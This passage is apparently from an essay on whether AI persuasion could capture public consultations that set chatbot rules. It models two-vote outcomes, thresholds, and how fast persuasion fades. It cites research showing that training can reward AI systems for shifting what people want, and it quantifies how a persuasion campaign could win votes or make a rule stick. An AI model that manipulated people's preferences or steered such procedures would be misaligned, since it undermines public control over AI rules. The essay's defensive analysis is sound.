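Time between votes also lets other people reply to an AI's claims. Participants can't check all of these claims during a conversation, but organisers with several months could, and they could publish the errors before the next vote.

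Drawing a new random sample of participants for each round adds further protection, because persuading the previous participants does not persuade the new ones. Someone trying to influence the new participants would have to reach them after their selection, when organisers can watch for it, or influence a large part of the population beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach may limit mass persuasion more than skill does.

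A later vote is not necessarily closer to what people would think after careful consideration, because the effects of good arguments may fade too. The human persuaders' effect had also almost disappeared after ten months. If people support a rule after an honest briefing and oppose it ten months later, they may no longer be under undue influence, or they may have forgotten why the rule made sense. Organisers could reduce this problem by repeating the same balanced briefing for everyone before each vote, although the second vote would then test the new briefing as well as the old opinions.

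### One rule, two votes

Suppose a panel votes twice, ten months apart, on whether chatbots should refuse to imitate a dead relative. Members' agreement, on a 0-to-100 scale, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 25, and everyone above 50 votes in favour. A few members would fall outside the scale, but this doesn't affect the count, which depends only on how many are above 50. The share in favour is Φ((mean − 50) / 25), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

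- **Without persuasion**, the share is Φ(−0.08) = 46.8%, and the rule fails.
- **Straight after everyone has a conversation worth 12.9 points**, the mean is 60.9 and the share is Φ(0.436) = 66.9%.
- **Ten months later, with 1.9 points left**, the mean is 49.9 and the share is Φ(−0.004) = 49.8%.

The persuader could win the first vote by talking to about 16% of members, chosen at random. The rule has 46.8% support without persuasion, so it needs another 3.2 percentage points to reach half. Talking to the whole panel would add 20.1 points, and 3.2 / 20.1 = 0.16. By the second vote, the remaining effect of talking to that 16% would raise support only to 47.3%, and the rule would clearly lose.

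If the persuader had reached everyone, the second vote would be too close to call. The rule would pass if slightly more than 2 points of the opinion change remained, and the confidence interval for the remaining change runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which corresponds to 47.4% to 52.1% support. The result hardly depends on how the remaining change is distributed among members. If 15% of them kept all 12.9 points and everyone else returned to their old opinion, support would again be 49.8%.

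Chance in selecting the panel also matters. If organisers draw 1,000 people from a population with a mean of 48, the rule wins a majority about 2% of the time without any persuasion. If an earlier campaign reached the whole population and still raises the mean by 1.9 points, the rule wins about 45% of the time. For an assembly of 40, the size of the Swiss one, the same campaign raises the probability of a majority from about 29% to about 43%. An effect of 1.9 points is tiny on the scale, but it can matter a great deal when opinion is almost evenly divided.

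The next table varies the starting average and keeps everything else the same.

| Average before | Support before | First vote, everyone reached | Share the persuader must reach to win it | Second vote, everyone reached once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 | 49.2% | 69.0% | 4% | 52.2% |
| 48 | 46.8% | 66.9% | 16% | 49.8% |
| 45 | 42.1% | 62.4% | 39% | 45.1% |
| 40 | 34.5% | 54.6% | 77% | 37.3% |

One round of conversations could win both votes only in the closest case. If the average starts below about 37, a persuader would not win the first vote even by talking with every member. Requiring a larger majority protects the procedure as much as starting with a larger margin does. If winning required two-thirds of the votes, a persuader who started from an average of 48 would have to talk with 99% of the panel instead of 16%.

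A 12.9-point shift is a generous assumption for anything outside a paid study. The shift in the eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion would be only 0.85 points on this scale, which would raise support only to 48.2% even if it reached everyone. But the example could understate the effect on a panel whose members have agreed to long conversations. Adding 12.9 points to everyone converts 38% of the rule's opponents, whereas the raw share converted in the first two expert-comparison experiments was 48%.

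### Holding opinion until the next vote

The strongest reason to doubt the protection is that persuasion doesn't have to last if someone can renew it before each decision. How much renewing it would achieve depends on whether a second conversation persuades people as well as the first, which is still unknown. The table gives the share of members a persuader would have to reach to win the second vote in the example.

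| Situation before the second vote | Share the persuader must reach |
|---|---|
| Same members, no new conversation | Not enough even at 100% |
| Same members, a new conversation works as well as the first | 14% |
| Same members, a new conversation works half as well | 24% |
| New members, nobody opposes the persuader | 16% |
| New members, an equally persuasive opponent reaches 30% | 45% |

In the two rows where the same members have a new conversation, the calculation adds the new effect to the 1.9 points left from the first. The persuader therefore has to repeat the work because the effect fades, but fading doesn't make each repetition much harder. A slow procedure takes more total work to influence, and each new campaign gives someone another chance to notice it. Neither of these helps much if conversations take little work and are private.

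An opposing campaign makes more difference than the delay. The last row assumes that opposing effects cancel out, so that someone who hears both sides ends where they started. If the two campaigns are equally persuasive and reach the same share of the panel, the rule gets about 47% of the vote and fails, as it would with no campaigning. Real arguments may not cancel out fully, and one side may have a better case. Still, making sure that every member hears both sides protects the first vote as well as the second.

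Equal access to AI would not guarantee an equal contest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides depend on the same few models, the companies that build them could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. These companies are third parties in most political disputes, but they may have a direct interest in the outcome of a vote on how chatbots should behave.

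Everyday use raises a different problem, because someone who talks to a model daily never has a ten-month gap in which the effects could fade. Many participants in these exercises are probably regular users. Huang and colleagues, for example, admitted only people who had recently discussed or read about generative AI, because others had submitted confused and irrelevant statements in pilot tests.

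Unprompted conversations can also change people's answers to the questions such exercises ask. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues found that answers about chatbot rules changed by an average of 1.30 points on a 0-to-10 scale after a conversation on the subject, compared with 0.94 points for general political questions. These figures don't measure a push towards one side, because they count changes in either direction, which can cancel out in the average opinion. They also include ordinary inconsistency between a person's two answers.

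Such influence counts as capture only if somebody is steering the outcome towards their own aims. A leaning in chatbots that nobody chose could still distort a consultation, but correcting it is a different task from stopping a campaign. It may also be harder to detect. If most people already use chatbots with a similar leaning before the first vote, their opinions may stay steady between votes, and organisers would see no sudden shift.

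*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version of this danger. It argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation. As AI replaces that participation, the pressure to serve people weakens, and losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losses in the others. This could happen without anyone planning it or any single AI system seeking power.

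Their argument implies that people could keep their votes in a value-setting procedure but lose much of their influence over the result. AI might supply the arguments they hear, the options they choose between and the summary of what they said. OpenAI's exercise already used AI for some of this work. Models generated the replies that participants ranked. In one of the two methods for drafting changes, a reasoning model also proposed new rules and tested them against the participants' rankings. The researchers found that the other method, in which a person drafted the proposals, picked up a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method had missed.

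One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people have time to notice and correct gradual change, and can use AI to understand and defend their own interests. Persuasion through facts could even leave voters better informed, if the facts are true. This is a fair objection to the idea that people must lose control, but it depends on somebody detecting the drift. Repeating a vote is a weak way to detect it when the voters all use the same products.

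A comparison group would help measure chatbots' influence. The 2025 US poll on AI regulation compared its participants with control groups, and a longer procedure could ask randomly chosen members to avoid chatbots for several weeks before a vote. Those members would still talk with friends and read articles that chatbots had influenced, so the comparison would probably underestimate the total effect. Existing persuasion experiments don't settle the question, since they last minutes or weeks, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with changes to whole institutions over years.

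### When a brief shift becomes a lasting rule

In the two-vote example, reaching 16% of members wins the first vote, but support falls to 47.3% by the second. If the rule needs majority confirmation to continue, or if a simple majority can repeal it, it ends after ten months because 52.7% now oppose it. If repeal requires 60%, the rule stays in force with minority support and without further persuasion.

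High thresholds protect against capture only if a rule must meet them to stay in force as well as to be adopted. A high threshold for adoption keeps out the results of a brief persuasion campaign, but if repeal also requires a high threshold, a rule that does get through stays in place after the opinions behind it have faded. Requiring two majorities several months apart before a rule takes effect would give the effects of persuasion time to fade, but it would delay good rules by the same amount.

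Statements needed more than majority support to enter the 2023 public constitution. Software sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other that did. Huang and colleagues accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% support in each group.

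On the bell curve from the example, 85% support requires an average of about 76. A contested rule that starts at 48 would need to gain 28 points in both groups, more than twice the effect of one conversation. A consensus test like this is very good at keeping out rules that a large minority opposes.

It offers less protection to rules that people already like. If both groups support a rule by 86%, its score is 0.74. If average agreement fell by 1.9 points, the size of the effect that remained after ten months, support would drop to 84% and the score to 0.71, below the cut-off. Half of all statements scored 0.70 or more, and many were so close to the cut-off that a small change could decide whether they were accepted. Omissions can distort a public constitution, and organisers who check only the accepted rules for signs of influence would miss this.

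In practice, companies decide whether public opinion changes their models' rules. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether more permissive rules might allow mass manipulation, and the company was less willing to change rules with higher authority over its models. Such a review can stop a temporary swing in opinion from becoming a rule, but it can also block a well-considered public judgement. It also lets someone influence the rules by persuading the reviewers instead of the public.

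*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, objects to this arrangement in the case of Anthropic, whose current constitution for Claude places the company above business customers and users. The essay also argues that a thorough document can appear to settle questions that should remain open to public debate. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council. More public control would give participants' opinions more weight, so it would be more important to know whether those opinions had been their own.

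OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. If persuasion changes a default about tone, a user who dislikes the result can ask for something else, but a user who dislikes a hard rule cannot. OpenAI revises the Model Spec regularly and typically writes it for behaviour it expects within three months. A mistaken rule therefore need not last, but revision will correct it only if someone asks whether people still support it. Public feedback is just one of several reasons for a revision.

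Even a temporary rule can influence the vote on its own renewal. Suppose participants decide that chatbots may volunteer opinions on moral questions. The company trains a model to follow this rule, millions of people talk with it, and ten months later some of them vote on whether to keep the rule. By then, the effects of the first campaign have faded, but talking with the model may have changed their views on whether chatbots should volunteer such opinions.

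Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of feedback in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a mathematical model in which people's preferences change over time and the AI's actions affect how they change. Many methods for training AI assume that preferences stay fixed. The paper shows that training under this assumption can reward a system for changing what people want, including by making them easier to satisfy, even in ways those people would not have chosen.

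It is hard to decide which of a person's preferences should count when they differ before and after talking with the AI. In the two-vote example, support for the rule is 46.8% before the conversation, 66.9% immediately after it and 49.8% ten months later. Using only the first figure would ignore anything people learned from the conversation, although organisers hold deliberative assemblies so that people can change their minds. Using only the second would favour whoever spoke to people last. Waiting for the third avoids that, but by then people may have forgotten good reasons as well as bad ones.

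Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a well-aligned system when preferences can change. Each either allowed influence that people would not want or was so cautious that it prevented useful help. They found that limiting how far ahead a system plans partly helps, because a system optimized only for immediate results has less incentive to change people's future preferences. This would do little about a person who deliberately uses a chatbot to influence a vote, because that person would do the long-term planning.

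Another reply, from Hewitt and colleagues, is to judge influence by the process that produced it. They argue that people who disagree about a rule can still agree that a deliberative poll is a legitimate way to change minds, and can use its results as a standard for chatbots. They warn against training models to match that standard, since a model could produce the same shifts in opinion by very different means. The poll results also go out of date quickly, especially on AI, where the facts and public attitudes change within a few years. So a procedure that runs for a year or more would need to repeat the deliberation as well as the votes.
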